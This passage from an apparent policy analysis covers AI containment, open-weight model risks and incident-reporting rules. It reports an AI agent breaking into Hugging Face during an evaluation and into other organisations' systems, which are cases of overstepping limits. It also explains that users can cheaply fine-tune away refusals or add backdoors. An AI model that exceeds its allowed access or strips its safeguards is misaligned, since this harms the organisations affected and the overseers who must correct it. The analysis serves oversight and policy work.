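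The engineering reply therefore explains most of what went wrong in the summer, but it is a reason to keep auditing containment. OpenAI itself warns that establishing security once isn't enough, because small, apparently unrelated changes can combine over days or weeks to open a gap. It recommends having AI agents constantly attack the defences to test whether they still hold.

### Models that anyone can download

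This kind of monitoring depends on a firm controlling the running system. When a developer publishes the weights, as most leading Chinese developers do, anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately. The developer receives no logs and can't switch the model off, and neither government sees how users modify it.

Changing a model costs very little compared with building one. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ten million tokens of new examples would take 6 × 49 billion × 10 million = 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about two hours on a single H100 chip. Pre-training took more than three million times as much computation. Renting one chip for two hours would cost four dollars, but the model is too large for one chip. Renting enough chips would probably cost hundreds of dollars, which almost any criminal group could afford. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the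 security firm CrowdStrike, who said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

An audit can still establish facts about the published file. Its hash identifies it exactly, and its weights never change, so another auditor can repeat the tests years later with better methods. That is harder with a closed model that the developer has altered or retired. But officials can learn little about an altered copy from an audit of the original, because the copy could have gained a backdoor or stopped refusing harmful requests.

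Open weights helped the investigators in July as well. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says it did in hours what would usually take days, and that the stolen credentials never left its systems.

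Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so the developer has to act beforehand. In autumn 2026 Alibaba withheld its latest Qwen weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' cyber abilities. In August, Z.ai had instead warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

Withholding the weights gives the most protection, provided nobody steals them, and also keeps the model available for monitoring. Reducing an ability gives less certain protection. If the developer only trains the model to refuse, a user can train the refusals away. If the developer removes material on attacks from the training data, a user has to find suitable material and teach the model the missing skill. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety firm Fangcun AI, calls this second method a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not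 perfect".

An auditor can measure how well a model's hacking ability has been removed by trying to restore it. Before release, a test team would get a fixed budget, perhaps $10,000 of computing and a collection of public hacking material, and see how much of the ability it could bring back. That would give officials a better idea of the risk than testing the unaltered model. This result would also go out of date as computing gets cheaper and the public material improves.

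### What firms must report

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. According to Goyal and colleagues, the law defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The breach injured nobody and began inside an evaluation. The Medicare break-in seems to fall outside the law for the same reasons.

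As passed in 2025, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. This deadline doesn't help when a firm takes 54 days to discover a problem. In a newsletter, OpenAI says it has called for changes to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Such monitoring would address both the delay and the gap in coverage if lawmakers also widened the definition of an incident.

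No federal law fills this gap, though the Super Intelligence Force is considering mandatory reporting. Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why it might be needed. For now, most reporting is voluntary.

OpenAI set out its own rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company said it had previously disclosed such cases in an "ad hoc" way, often waiting until it had several to report together (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). Any employee can now flag a case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting a third party fall into this category, with an initial notice "as soon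 as possible". The framework therefore sets no fixed deadline for incidents like the Medicare one, where an outside organisation has the greatest need to know.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot have also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened.

China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines. Most organisations have four hours to report a serious incident to the authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The rules seem designed mainly for an organisation whose own network has suffered an incident, so it is less clear what they require of a developer whose agent has broken into somebody else's. Requiring the victim to report works only if the victim notices the incident. Hugging Face did, but the Australian agency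 confirmed the weakness in its portal only after OpenAI's email.

A report also needs somebody to read it. OpenAI emailed a mailbox for public tips that the agency checked once a day. The agency's security staff did not open the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.
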